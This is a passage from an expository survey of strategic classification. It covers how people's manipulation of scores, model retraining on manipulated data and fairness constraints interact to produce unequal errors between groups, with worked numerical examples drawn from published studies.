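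In the example above, the institution could also have started at 0.7, because both thresholds produce the same number of errors. Hu and colleagues also give an example without this tie, in which costs rise steeply at first and then flatten out. People qualify at a true score of 0.4 in A and 0.3 in B. Without a subsidy, the institution's best threshold is about 0.398, which produces no errors in B but wrongly accepts 12.8% of A. When it can subsidise B, it pays about 44% of B's costs and raises the threshold to 0.546. It then makes no errors in A but wrongly rejects 4.8% of B. After the subsidy, a member of B with a true score of 0.35 has to spend 0.99 to be accepted, up from 0.47.

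Such examples prove that a subsidy can do harm, but not how often it would. In another example from Hu and colleagues, the institution weights false negatives twice as heavily as false positives. The paradox still appears, but the harm is tiny because the best subsidy covers only 0.6% of B's costs and moves the threshold from 0.55 to 0.552. They also point out that an institution can avoid the problem by not changing how it judges people when it introduces the subsidy.

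*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) reaches a more hopeful result in a model where people can truly improve as well as manipulate. Its subsidies lower the cost of improving for everyone. As they grow, each group's cost and the difference between the groups approach zero, and the institution benefits too. The shrinking costs and difference are close to true by definition, since a subsidy that covers nearly the whole cost leaves little that could differ. The change in the institution's interests matters more. When an applicant spends money on real improvement, the institution gets a better applicant, so it has less reason to raise the threshold against her.

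Even the advantaged group may lose from its ability to manipulate. If nobody in the example could change a score, a threshold of 0.5 would produce no errors and the average net gain would be 0.50 in each group. With manipulation and a threshold of 0.65, the average net gain is 0.45 in A and 0.40 in B, and the institution makes errors. Hu and colleagues prove that both groups and the institution can all be better off without manipulation.

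### What the result depends on

Hu and colleagues assume that the institution knows what manipulation costs each group. If it is wrong about those costs, both groups can benefit from its errors. Suppose it sets a threshold of 0.6, but a new service has cut the cost to 4 in A and 5 in B. The institution then wrongly accepts 15% of A and 10% of B. The group that can raise its scores further still has the higher acceptance rate at any threshold.

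Costs may also depend on the rule. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies an institution that does not know the costs exactly and affects them through its choice of weights. For instance, a college that changes the weight on test scores may change how hard the scores are to raise. In the paper's numerical experiments, a rule that allowed for this effect was more accurate than one that ignored it, because it used weights that made manipulation more costly.

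The assumption that manipulation does not improve real quality matters more. Suppose instead that every point an applicant adds to her score also adds half a point of real quality. At a threshold of 0.6, a member of A who starts at 0.4 ends with a true score of 0.5 and is qualified. The false positives in A disappear, and the institution makes no errors in either group. But 60% of A is now qualified, compared with 50% of B, because members of B who started between 0.4 and 0.5 could not improve as much. The inequality is now in the qualification rates instead of the errors, and measures such as equal opportunity do not detect it. Hu and colleagues warn that cases of real improvement may be more troubling because the resulting differences look justified.

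Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, study what an institution can do when its decisions change how people really behave. They let the institution vary the stakes, which Hu and colleagues hold fixed. The stakes are how much a decision is worth to the person it affects. In the example with real improvement, the institution could make acceptance worth 2 to members of B, perhaps by offering them larger loans. Members of B would then spend up to 2 and stretch by 0.2, and 60% of each group would qualify.

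In Penn and Patty's version, the institution sees only a noisy signal of how people behave. It first equalises the error rates by making some decisions at random, and then adjusts the stakes until both groups behave alike. Error rates are then equal and an acceptance means the same thing in both groups, but the same decision brings different rewards or penalties to each group. They note that fines scaled to income already work on this principle.

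The result also requires that members of A need at least as high a true score as members of B to be qualified. Hu and colleagues justify this with American college admission tests. Scores on these tests differ by race even before anyone pays for coaching, so the same score may reflect more ability in a disadvantaged student. If the same score instead reflected less ability in members of B, the errors could reverse. With a true cutoff of 0.65 for B and 0.5 for A, the perfect thresholds would be 0.75 for B and 0.7 for A. Any threshold between them would wrongly accept some members of B and wrongly reject some members of A.

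### When the needy manipulate more cheaply

The assumption that the advantaged group can manipulate more easily fits some of the evidence. Wealthy taxpayers can spread the fixed cost of a shell company over more hidden income than others. But the Georgian families whose decision to seek a new interview depended on the benefit threshold were more likely to be rural, and somewhat poorer, than others with similar scores.

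Poor people may manipulate more because they need the money more, even if it takes them just as much effort. The model can accommodate this because it depends on the cost of manipulation relative to the value of acceptance, and Hu and colleagues note that their cost condition can arise from differences in either. In the model, a family that values a benefit twice as much will go twice as far to get it.

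McConnell and Millán-Quijano describe the decision with a formula in the style of the economist Gary Becker's model of crime. A family asks for a new interview if

p(1 − q)G − qL > C

where p is the chance that the interview lowers its score, q is the chance that the agency catches it giving false information, G is the gain in wellbeing from a higher benefit, L is the loss from a suspension, and C is the time and trouble of asking. Just above the threshold, a couple with two children could gain 120 lari a month and risked losing the 100 lari they already received. Poorer families feel both amounts more. Rural families also had animals that they could move out of sight, which raises p.

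Manipulation by such families could correct mistakes in the formula. Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 0 (poorest) to 100 among both town and rural families, and those at 50 or below should get help. The formula counts animals as wealth and scores every rural family 10 points too high. With no manipulation and a threshold of 50, it wrongly excludes the 10% of rural families whose true scores lie between 40 and 50.

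If town families can take up to 10 points off their scores and rural families up to 20, the agency can avoid all errors by lowering the threshold to 40. A town family at 50 can then get down to 40, and so can a rural family at 50 that the formula had put at 60. If town families can instead take off 20 points and rural families only 10, the agency's best options are to misjudge 20% of one group or split the same number of errors between the two.

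Manipulation therefore helps only if the people the formula wrongly excludes can manipulate more easily than those it rightly excludes, and by about the right amount. Even then, it can leave honest families without help, which the errors do not reflect. With the threshold at 40, a rural family with a true score between 30 and 50 is poor enough to deserve help but gets nothing if it reports its animals honestly.

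Georgia's formula did leave many poor families out. *Assessing the targeting system in Georgia* (Honorati, Sormani and Carraro) reports that the programme covered 69% of the poorest tenth of the population and estimates that an updated formula would cover 77%. The formula therefore accounts for at least eight of the 31 missing percentage points. Other families may be missing for different reasons, such as never having applied.

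It is less certain that the families who manipulated were among those the formula had misjudged. McConnell and Millán-Quijano call the manipulation needs-driven. Besides the lower baseline incomes, they find that men in families that asked for a new interview went on to earn about a fifth less in formal jobs than men in a comparison group that had not asked. But they did not measure each family's true need independently of the interviews. Having livestock to hide is also a poor guide to need, since a destitute family with no animals had less to gain from a second interview. An updated formula could reach some of the excluded families without requiring anyone to hide livestock.

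## What happens when models are retrained on manipulated data

Institutions usually refit their models on new cases, partly because people learn the old rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, describe this as a common defence against manipulation, often combined with keeping the rule secret. But the new cases come from people who were responding to the previous rule, so that rule affects the data used to fit the next one.

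### How a rule changes its own training data

In the earlier example, people in groups A and B qualify at a true score of 0.5 and can raise their recorded scores by up to 0.2 in A and 0.1 in B. If the institution starts with a threshold of 0.5, applicants respond to it, and the institution stores their recorded scores and later learns who was really qualified. Analysts fit the next rule to these scores and outcomes. Applicants then respond to that rule, and their new scores are used in the next round of training.

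The responses change the records in two ways. They shift the feature, raising the share of group A with a score of 0.5 or more from 50% to 70%. They also change what the feature predicts. Before the responses, everyone with a score of 0.5 or more is qualified. Afterwards, only 71% of people with such scores in group A are qualified, and 83% in group B.

A shift in scores does less harm when the relationship between score and real quality stays the same. If everyone who raised their score also raised their real quality by the same amount, more people would score above 0.5, but they would all be qualified and the old threshold would still be right. Manipulation makes unqualified people look qualified, so the old threshold becomes wrong. Retraining adjusts the threshold to the new records, but it cannot separate qualified and unqualified people who now have the same score.

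### Retraining with two groups

Suppose the analysts can move the threshold in steps of 0.005, and keep it where it is unless another value would have made fewer errors on the latest records. After the first round, a fifth of A and a tenth of B have a score of exactly 0.5. None of them is qualified, while everyone above 0.5 is. The analysts therefore raise the threshold to 0.505, and applicants raise their scores to match.

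As the threshold rises, the bunch stays the same size but its members change. Each step adds some qualified people who used to pass without changing anything, and loses some unqualified people who can no longer reach the threshold. The analysts stop when half of the bunch is qualified, because rejecting it would then turn away as many qualified people as unqualified ones. This happens after 15 steps, at a threshold of 0.575.

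| Threshold | Share of A's bunch who are qualified | Share of B's bunch who are qualified | Share of both bunches together | Errors among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 0.55 | 25% | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| 0.575 | 37.5% | 75% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 100% | 67% | 5% |

Retraining halves the error rate but stops before the threshold reaches 0.6, where the error rate would be even lower. The analysts miss this because they test each threshold on records that people produced in response to the current one. On the records produced under a threshold of 0.575, a threshold of 0.6 seems to reject everyone bunched at 0.575 and some people just above it, for an error rate of 10%. If the threshold were actually raised to 0.6, the qualified people would raise their scores to meet it and the least qualified would give up, so the error rate would be 5%.

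The same recorded score now corresponds to different shares of qualified people in the two groups. Of the people bunched at 0.575, 37.5% are qualified in group A and 75% in group B. A model that does not use group membership estimates 50% for both, which is too high for A and too low for B. If a lender used that estimate to set interest rates, creditworthy people in B would pay more because of unqualified people in A.

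Letting the analysts use group membership would correct those estimates but would not reduce total errors. With a separate threshold for each group, retraining would stop at 0.6 for A and 0.55 for B, where half of each bunch is again qualified. The perfect thresholds are 0.7 and 0.6, so the institution would wrongly accept 10% of A and 5% of B, which is still 7.5% of all applicants.

Retraining can also undo a cautious rule. Suppose the institution starts with a threshold of 0.65, which wrongly accepts 5% of A and wrongly rejects 5% of B. The wrongly rejected members of B have honest scores between 0.5 and 0.55, so the analysts see that a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted them without admitting any more unqualified people. They expect the overall error rate to fall from 5% to 2.5%, but it rises to 15% once people respond to the lower threshold. A lender that learns outcomes only for the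 people it accepts would not make this mistake, but it would never find out that the rejected members of B were creditworthy.

### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies such feedback in general. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it was meant to predict. One example is a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case in which people change their features but their real outcomes usually stay the same.

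Write θ for a rule, D(θ) for the data that arise when the institution uses it, and ℓ for the loss from one decision. Retraining picks, in each round, the rule that would have done best on the data from the previous round:

θ_next = the rule θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ_current)

A rule is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces yields the same rule. It is performatively optimal if no other rule has a lower loss when each rule's loss is measured after people respond to it. The optimal rule is the institution's best choice in the strategic classification game. In the two-group example, a threshold of 0.575 is stable but not optimal. A threshold of 0.6 is both, but retraining from 0.5 never reaches it.

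Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes only gradually as the rule or the data change. It must also be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a minimum amount in every direction. And people must not respond too much. If β limits how fast the slope can change, γ is the minimum curvature, and ε measures how far the data move when the rule changes by one unit, the last condition is

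ε < γ/β

Each round of retraining then reduces the distance to the stable rule to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was at the start. The stable rule is also close to the optimal one when people change their behaviour only slightly in response to the rule. If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, if an outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, a forecaster who retrains will switch between 1 and 0 forever.

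The theorem does not cover the two-group example because a count of wrong decisions is not a strongly convex loss. Retraining still settles in that example, but the stable point is not unique, since retraining would leave any threshold from 0.575 to 0.6 unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining with 18,357 real credit records. They let people change three of the ten features (the share of their credit they used, and their numbers of open credit lines and property loans) and kept the real outcomes fixed. Retraining settled within a few rounds when features were hard to change and people changed them little, but failed to settle when features were easy to change and people changed them a lot. Changing features was equally hard for everyone in the simulation, so it provides no evidence about differences between groups.

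### Swinging between bad rules

In a more extreme example, Björkegren and colleagues simulated 10,000 people with three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and an institution that wants to give each person the right amount of something, such as credit. The institution's loss is the squared difference between the amount it gives and the right amount. The right amount depends almost entirely on x₁, which is also the easiest feature to manipulate. Changing x₂ costs twice as much as changing x₁, and changing x₃ costs four times as much. A random half of the people can manipulate their features at a tenth of the cost the others face.

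| Rule | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Weight on x₃ | Loss on its training data | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, fitted to honest records | 3.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | −0.02 | 2.84 | −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 3.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 3.54 | −0.52 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| Strategy-robust rule | 0.29 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

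The first model gives higher scores to people with a high x₁, so people raise it. The simulation's settings imply that they raise it by about 3 units if manipulation is hard for them and by about 30 if it is easy, although x₁ normally varies by only about 1 unit from person to person. In the new records, x₁ mostly measures how easily someone can manipulate it, so the retrained model uses x₂ and x₃ instead. People then stop changing x₁ and start changing x₂ and x₃. As a result, x₁ again reflects real differences between people, and the next model uses it again.

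The training loss never exceeds 2 for any of the retrained models in the table, so analysts who checked only that loss would see nothing wrong. The strategy-robust rule, which analysts train on a forecast of how people will respond, fits honest records worse but performs far better when deployed.

Retraining changes the rules, but the same people keep gaining. The weights and manipulation costs imply that the first model gives about 91 too much to each person with low costs and about 9 too much to each other person. After one round of retraining, the figures are about 54 and 5. Björkegren and colleagues assigned the low costs at random, but if one demographic group had more people with low costs, that group would gain in every round.

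They chose these costs to illustrate a case in which manipulation matters a lot. They also assumed that everyone knows the exact weights and responds perfectly, which makes the swings larger than they would be if the rule were secret. In other cases retraining settles. Training on data from all earlier rounds can also dampen the swings, though the resulting rule may still be worse than a strategy-robust one.

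A second simulation used manipulation costs from a field experiment in Kenya, where an app recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to what it predicted about them. For predictions of income and of intelligence test results, about four rounds of retraining brought the model close to the strategy-robust rule. Further rounds made the model slightly worse at predicting income, and eventually worse at predicting intelligence than before any retraining. The researchers tested strategy-robust rules on people in Kenya but only simulated the retraining.

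### A rule that fits the larger group

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines how retraining affects groups of different sizes. One example uses the same true scores and cutoff as the one above, but group A makes up 70% of the applicants, and everyone raises their score, including those who would have passed anyway. At the threshold where retraining settles, each member of A has added 0.125 to their score and each member of B about 0.006.

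Retraining moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.625. The new threshold classifies everyone in group A correctly, because their scores have all moved by the same amount and the qualified people still have the highest scores. In group B, the institution rejects qualified people who make up about 12% of the group.

The errors now harm B directly, whereas in the bunching example most of them were wrong acceptances in A. The difference comes mainly from who responds and less from the sizes of the groups. If A made up 70% of the applicants in the bunching example, retraining would stop at 0.585 instead of 0.575. Bunching is more realistic where people know the threshold, as the records from Colombia and Georgia suggest. Jin and colleagues' version fits better where people know what raises a score but not how much they need.

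People can also leave a system that serves them badly. In another of Jin and colleagues' examples, group A starts with 70% of the users, and a model predicts a number that is 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B. The best single prediction for this mix is 0.7, which is closer to the truth for A. Some members of B leave, and A's share rises to 74%. The retrained model fits A even better, and this continues until nobody from B remains. The final model would look very accurate because only the people it suited would be left in the data.

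### Models that label their own training data

Retraining on true outcomes is the easier case, but outcomes can take years to appear and checking people costs money, so some institutions use the current model's decisions as labels for the next one. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) models what happens when applicants respond to such a system.

In every round, new applicants from the same population see the previous round's model and change their features if acceptance is worth the effort or expense. The institution adds some of these applicants to its training data and labels each one qualified or unqualified according to the model's decision. It also adds a smaller group, labelled by human reviewers and drawn from the population as it was before anyone changed their features. The main experiments used 2,000 model labels and 100 human labels in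 each round.

Xie and Zhang illustrate the effect with ten people:

1. The training data contain four people, two of them qualified, so the model learns that half of people qualify.
2. Four new applicants respond to the model. Three of them are now qualified and one is not, but the model accepts all four.
3. All four go into the training data as qualified.
4. Human reviewers label two more people, one as qualified and one as unqualified.
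5. The training data now contain seven qualified people out of ten, so the next model accepts more people.

In one theoretical model, the expected acceptance rate provably rises in every round of retraining. If the ratio of human labels to model labels is low enough, the institution ends up accepting everyone.

Meanwhile, the share of applicants who are truly qualified can fall. When the model becomes more generous, fewer people need to improve to be accepted, and those who do can stop sooner. Xie and Zhang prove that the qualification rate falls or stays the same after the first round if, among the people the first model rejects, the share of people below each score and the chance of being qualified at each score both follow curves that bend upwards. The result also holds when scores are evenly spread and the chance of being qualified rises in a straight line. The qualification rate never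 drops below its level before anyone responded, because Xie and Zhang assume that applicants can only improve.

In Xie and Zhang's model, all changes in applicants' features are real improvements. The relationship between features and qualification stays the same, so the growing error comes from the labels, not from deception. Xie and Zhang did not study the case where applicants only manipulate their records. In that case, the true qualification rate would stay at its starting level, and any rise in acceptances would mean more mistakes.

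The researchers tested the results on two artificial datasets and two public sets of credit data. They generated a larger artificial population with similar features from the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 people. The Credit Approval data met none of the theory's assumptions. On average over 100 runs, acceptance rose and qualification fell after the first round in each case. The researchers simulated applicants' responses throughout, so the credit data make the starting point realistic but not the behaviour.

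One proposed remedy uses the model's uncertainty to label applicants. If the model gives an applicant a 60% chance of being qualified, the institution labels her as qualified with a probability of 60% instead of always. This stops the steady rise in acceptance, but it also preserves any error in the original human labels.

### Fairness in each round of retraining

Xie and Zhang then consider two groups that have the same features and costs, but human reviewers overrate one and underrate the other. Under the ordinary process, the underrated group stays behind until the institution accepts everybody in both groups, which achieves demographic parity but makes the decisions useless. If labels are instead drawn at random according to the model's estimates, the gap does not change.

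An institution can temporarily close the gap in acceptance rates between groups by using random labels for the overrated group and the ordinary process for the underrated one. Acceptance then stays steady in the overrated group and rises in the other, so the gap shrinks and later reopens in the opposite direction. In one simulation the gap was smallest after five rounds of retraining, and Xie and Zhang suggest that an institution could stop retraining at that point. However, it would be deliberately treating the groups differently and accepting more people from the underrated group without checking whether they were qualified.

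Institutions more often try to keep decisions fair by imposing the same constraint every time they retrain. Xie and Zhang study demographic parity, with a separate threshold for each group, and allow the groups to differ in their features and costs. If the most accurate threshold for a disadvantaged group is 0.6 but the constraint lowers it to 0.5, someone at 0.45 who would have improved to 0.6 now only needs to reach 0.5.

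They call a group disadvantaged if it would have a lower acceptance rate than the other group under the most accurate thresholds. They prove that without the constraint, there are always some combinations of features and costs in which the disadvantaged group overtakes the other. With the constraint, the group stays disadvantaged in the next round, provided people know the threshold accurately enough. The constraint gives both groups equal acceptance rates while it is in place, but the disadvantaged group would fall behind again if the institution removed it. The theorem shows only that some disadvantaged groups could catch up without the constraint, not that most would.

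A fairness rule can also prevent retraining from settling on a stable model. One common method gives more weight to whichever group the current model serves worse. In an example by Jin and colleagues, two groups have values of 1 and −1, and each group grows when the prediction is closer to its own value. The method first predicts 0.2, which is closer to the first group's value, so it then puts more weight on the second group and predicts −0.2. It keeps switching between these two predictions. Jin and colleagues avoid this with a penalty that increases smoothly with each group's loss. In a simulation with credit data, in which people changed their features and badly served groups shrank, the penalty reduced the difference in losses between age groups.

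A fairer rule can also be better for the lender over time. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study lending in which nobody manipulates, but repaying a loan raises a person's score and defaulting lowers it. The lender chooses how much weight to give fairness and keeps that rule while scores change. For a fairness measure that never lowers any group's acceptance rate, they prove that a small weight on fairness can be worse for the lender than a larger one, and no better for applicants. This happens if lending to disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than rejecting them would. They found the same pattern with American credit scores.

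They also identify a case in which a lender gains because applicants become less qualified. If the lender counts only how often its decisions are right, its results can improve because rejections are then correct more often. An institution whose accuracy rises after retraining therefore needs to check whether the people it judges have become better or worse off.

### Blocked applications as proof of fraud

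In Xie and Zhang's model, the institution becomes too generous because it treats its acceptances as proof that people are qualified. Fraud detection can become too strict for a similar reason. When a bank blocks an account application, it never learns whether the applicant was a fraudster. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) reports that companies commonly label such applications as fraud when they train the next model.

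The researchers, most of whom worked at the fraud detection company Feedzai, tested the effect on more than 500,000 online applications to a large bank over eight months. About 1% were fraudulent. They trained a model on three months of data, used the next month to set a threshold at which it would block 5% of legitimate applicants, and tested it on the month after. They ran four rounds of this, each starting a month later than the last. From the second round on, the training data labelled as fraud every application that an earlier model had blocked, along with the fraud it had missed.

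By the labels available to the bank, the model continued to block 5% of legitimate applicants, but by the true labels, the share of legitimate older applicants it blocked rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. The gap between older and younger applicants also widened. Separate thresholds for the two age groups did not solve the problem, because the researchers had to set them using the same wrong labels. Discarding the oldest data brought the bank's estimate closer to the truth but increased the gap between age groups.

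Pombal and colleagues separately tested what happens when fraudsters adapt. They added two invented features that made fraud easier to detect in one of two invented groups, then assumed that the fraudsters in that group had learned to avoid detection, which made the features useless. Of 50 models, those that had worked best before this change were neither the most accurate nor the fairest afterwards, because they had relied on the two added features instead of weaker patterns that would still have worked.

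These tests replayed old data from real applications. One retrained the model repeatedly and another included fraudsters who adapted to new models, but neither did both. None of the retraining studies here follows a real institution through the whole loop, in which people respond to a rule, the rule is retrained, and the new rule makes unequal errors. Such a study would need data on people's features before they responded and true outcomes for the people the institution rejected. The European bank whose loan officers changed applications had kept the earlier versions, but it had no outcomes for rejected applicants.

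### When institutions copy each other

The models discussed so far have one institution responding to its own applicants. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2026), in *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, model many competing institutions, each of which sets a medium or high score threshold. Good applicants, who would repay a loan, can either raise their scores at some cost or do nothing. Bad applicants, who would not repay, can fake a better score at a low cost or truly improve at a higher one. Occasionally, an institution or applicant compares itself with another of the same kind and tends to copy whichever is doing better.

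The researchers first assume that faking works against a medium threshold but not a high one. They set the value of a loan to an applicant at 50, the cost of faking at 1 and the cost of improving at 5. An institution gains 15 from a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one. With 100 institutions, 100 good applicants and 100 bad ones, nearly all institutions end up with high thresholds. Good applicants pay to reach these thresholds and bad applicants who fake are rejected, so every decision is correct. If records were honest, the good applicants would not have to bear this cost.

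A medium threshold earns institutions more if more than 50/(50 + 15), or about 77%, of applicants are good, because the gains from good loans then outweigh the losses from fakers. When the researchers raised the share of good applicants to 80%, medium thresholds became the most common result. Good applicants no longer had to pay, but institutions accepted the bad applicants who faked.

With the same 80% share, reducing the number of institutions from 100 to 10 made high thresholds more common again, but they were most common with about 30 institutions. When there are few institutions, one that switches to a high threshold by chance can more easily spread that choice to all the others, but such switches also happen less often because there are fewer institutions to make them.

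The effect appeared even when the researchers assumed that bad applicants could not fake their way past a medium threshold. With equal numbers of good and bad applicants and 100 institutions, medium thresholds prevailed, and bad applicants improved honestly. With only 10 institutions, thresholds were high about 14% of the time. Good applicants then incurred costs to reach them, while bad applicants tried to fake their scores and failed. All good applicants have the same costs in the model, so it does not show which groups would bear the most. The earlier results on unequal costs suggest that a high threshold would be hardest on applicants with the highest costs of raising a score.

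## How fairness constraints work when applicants respond

An institution that does not want its rule to favour one group can add a fairness constraint when it trains the rule. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, write the training problem as

maximise (1 − α) × accuracy − α × |M_A − M_B|

where M_A and M_B are the same statistic measured in groups A and B, and α is the weight on fairness, between 0 and 1. If M is the acceptance rate, the constraint pushes the rule towards demographic parity. If M is the acceptance rate among qualified people, it pushes towards equal opportunity, and M can also be the share of unqualified people accepted. Another version maximises accuracy on the condition that the gap between M_A and M_B stays below a fixed limit.

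Either way, analysts usually measure the gap on the records they train on. In the earlier two-group example, where A can raise its scores further than B, a threshold of 0.5 accepts half of each group on honest records, so there is no gap and the constraint changes nothing. Once people respond, the institution accepts 70% of A and 60% of B.

The studies in this section use theorems and calculations to examine such failures. Some use real records, but in all of them the researchers computed how people would respond. None observed anyone manipulating a record to get past a fairness constraint.

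### Fairer in training, less fair in use

A constraint can also make matters worse than having none, even when manipulating a score is equally hard for everyone. Suppose a lender must decide from a single score between 0 and 1, without using group membership. Groups A and B are the same size, and their combined scores are spread evenly. A's share of the applicants at each score equals the score, so nine in ten applicants at 0.9 belong to A. If the lender accepts everyone who scores above t, it accepts 1 − t² of A and (1 − t)² of B, a gap of 2t(1 − t). The gap is largest at a threshold of 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the lender accepts nearly everybody or nearly nobody.

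People with a true score of 0.6 or more repay. Without a constraint, the lender sets its threshold at 0.6, makes no errors on honest records, and accepts 64% of group A and 16% of group B, a gap of 48 percentage points. If the gap must be no more than 32 points, the threshold has to be at least 0.8 or at most 0.2. At 0.8 the lender wrongly rejects 20% of applicants, and at 0.2 it wrongly accepts 40%, so it chooses 0.8.

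If everyone can raise their score by up to 0.3, a threshold of 0.8 admits people with true scores of 0.5 or more, and a threshold of 0.6 admits people with true scores of 0.3 or more. The table shows what happens as people can raise their scores further.

| Most anyone can add to a score | Gap, ordinary rule (0.6) | Gap, constrained rule (0.8) | Errors, ordinary rule | Errors, constrained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
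| 0 | 48 points | 32 points | 0% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 50 points | 42 points | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 48 points | 48 points | 20% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 42 points | 50 points | 30% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 32 points | 48 points | 40% | 20% |

The constraint narrowed the gap by excluding people with scores between 0.6 and 0.8, 70% of whom belong to A. These people are also closest to the new threshold, so they are the first to raise their scores back above it. The ordinary rule ends up with the smaller gap because it accepts many people with low scores, who mostly belong to B and will not repay. The constrained rule becomes the more accurate of the two because its extra strictness offsets the manipulation.

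Estornell and colleagues use the term "fairness reversal" for cases where a fairness-constrained rule becomes less fair than the ordinary rule once people manipulate their scores. They prove that, with one score and one threshold, this happens over some range of manipulation budgets (the most that people will spend on changing a score) if and only if the constrained rule has the higher threshold. The theorem covers gaps between groups in acceptance rates overall, among the qualified, and among the unqualified. It requires that, as scores rise, the chance of being qualified and the chance of belonging to the advantaged group each cross a certain level only once. For the gaps among the qualified and among the unqualified, it also requires that group and qualification are unrelated among people with the same score.

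Whether the constrained rule is stricter depends on where the gap is largest. In the example the gap peaks at 0.5, below the ordinary threshold of 0.6, so a small rise in the threshold narrows it. A small rise has this effect when the advantaged group is overrepresented just above the ordinary threshold. If people qualified at 0.4 instead, the lender would meet the 32-point limit with the fewest errors by lowering its threshold from 0.4 to 0.2. Manipulation could not then make the constrained rule less fair than the ordinary one. An institution that can choose between rejecting more of group A and admitting more of group B therefore has a reason to admit more of B, although in the original example this would double its errors on honest records.

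The results for rules with many features are weaker. Estornell and colleagues prove that reversals can occur for some populations and some costs, and that a reversal will occur under a stricter linear rule when costs grow with the straight-line distance between a person's original and changed features.

To see how common the conditions are, they used three standard datasets, with groups defined by race. One records whether defendants reoffended, another whether law students passed the bar exam, and the third whether communities had high crime. When they trained thresholds on a single feature, the constrained threshold was higher than the ordinary one in most cases. The exceptions were mainly features where the gap was negligible or peaked above the ordinary threshold.

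They then trained logistic regressions, support vector machines and neural networks on many features, added fairness constraints with two published algorithms, and computed the best change each person could make within a given budget. Reversals were common in the law school and crime data for every combination of model, algorithm and fairness measure. Reversals were rare in the reoffending data, where the features that predict the outcome are less closely tied to race.

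These experiments are good evidence that real populations are often distributed in a way that leads to a reversal, but poor evidence about how people would respond. The crime data describe communities rather than individual applicants, and some features in the reoffending data, such as counts of juvenile offences, are official records that a defendant could hardly change.

### When anticipating manipulation widens the gap

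The lender in the example ignored manipulation. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, compare it with an institution that anticipates manipulation and can set a separate threshold for each group. In their model, only unqualified people manipulate, and they do it by imitating the qualified, as when a student pays someone else to sit an exam. The price differs from person to person but does not depend on how much the score improves. Acceptance is worth 1, so a student cheats if

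chance that a qualified person passes − chance that an unqualified person passes ≥ her cost

Suppose that 90% of qualified and 40% of unqualified students pass an exam with a pass mark of 60. An unqualified student who hires a qualified stand-in raises their chance of passing by 50 percentage points. The gain is 14 points at a pass mark of 30, where 99% of qualified and 85% of unqualified students pass, and 9 points at a pass mark of 95, where 10% and 1% pass. Cheating helps most at a middling pass mark, so an institution that anticipates it moves the pass mark away from the middle.

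If an institution loses as much from accepting an unqualified applicant as it gains from accepting a qualified one, it lowers the threshold for a group in which more than half are qualified, since it loses little by accepting nearly everyone. It raises the threshold for a group in which more than half are unqualified. If one group is mostly qualified and the other mostly unqualified, the two thresholds therefore move apart. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap between the groups then widens, under a condition on how scores are distributed. The condition holds, for instance, if qualified people have the same score distribution in both groups and unqualified people do too.

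If both groups are mostly unqualified, the institution raises both thresholds and the gap can narrow. It narrows if manipulation is easy enough for the advantaged group, because the institution then raises that group's threshold more. If manipulation is even easier, the advantaged group can become the disadvantaged one.

Zhang and colleagues calculated these effects for the 2003 American credit scores that Hardt, Price and Srebro had used. They had no data on manipulation costs, so they assumed a distribution of costs for each group. They measured fairness using the scores from before any manipulation. The table gives the gap between white and Black borrowers.

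| Fairness measure | Lender ignores manipulation | Lender anticipates it, equal costs | Lender anticipates it, lower costs for Black borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 13.6 points | 35.5 points | 55.6 points |
| Demographic parity | 44.9 points | 61.1 points | 68.0 points |

Easier manipulation does not help Black borrowers here, because the lender knows about it and raises the threshold for all of them. Qualified people never manipulate in this model, so the higher threshold also shuts out people who would have repaid. The gaps between Black and Hispanic borrowers and between Black and Asian borrowers widened in the same way. Lenders can seldom legally use race-based thresholds, so the figures illustrate the mechanism rather than estimate effects in the credit market.

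### When a constraint encourages manipulation

Zhang and colleagues also modelled an institution that anticipates manipulation and must meet a fairness constraint. The constraint often raises one group's threshold and lowers the other's. Its effect on cheating depends on whether each threshold moves towards or away from the middling level at which applicants gain most from cheating.

If group A is large and nearly all qualified, and group B is small and mostly unqualified, an institution without a fairness constraint sets a very low threshold for A and a high one for B, and few people in either group cheat. The constraint brings the two thresholds closer together. Because A is large, the institution raises A's threshold only slightly, which makes cheating in A a little more worthwhile. B's threshold falls much further, through the middle range to a low level, so cheating in B can decline.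 If it stopped in the middle range, cheating in B would surge.

The effect of a fairness constraint also depends on group size, qualification rate and the cost of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues prove that a constraint can reduce manipulation in both groups, but in the credit data they found that at some costs it increased manipulation among both Black and Hispanic borrowers. For white and Asian borrowers, equal opportunity and demographic parity sometimes had opposite effects. An institution would have to know its applicants' costs fairly well to predict whether a constraint would increase or reduce manipulation.

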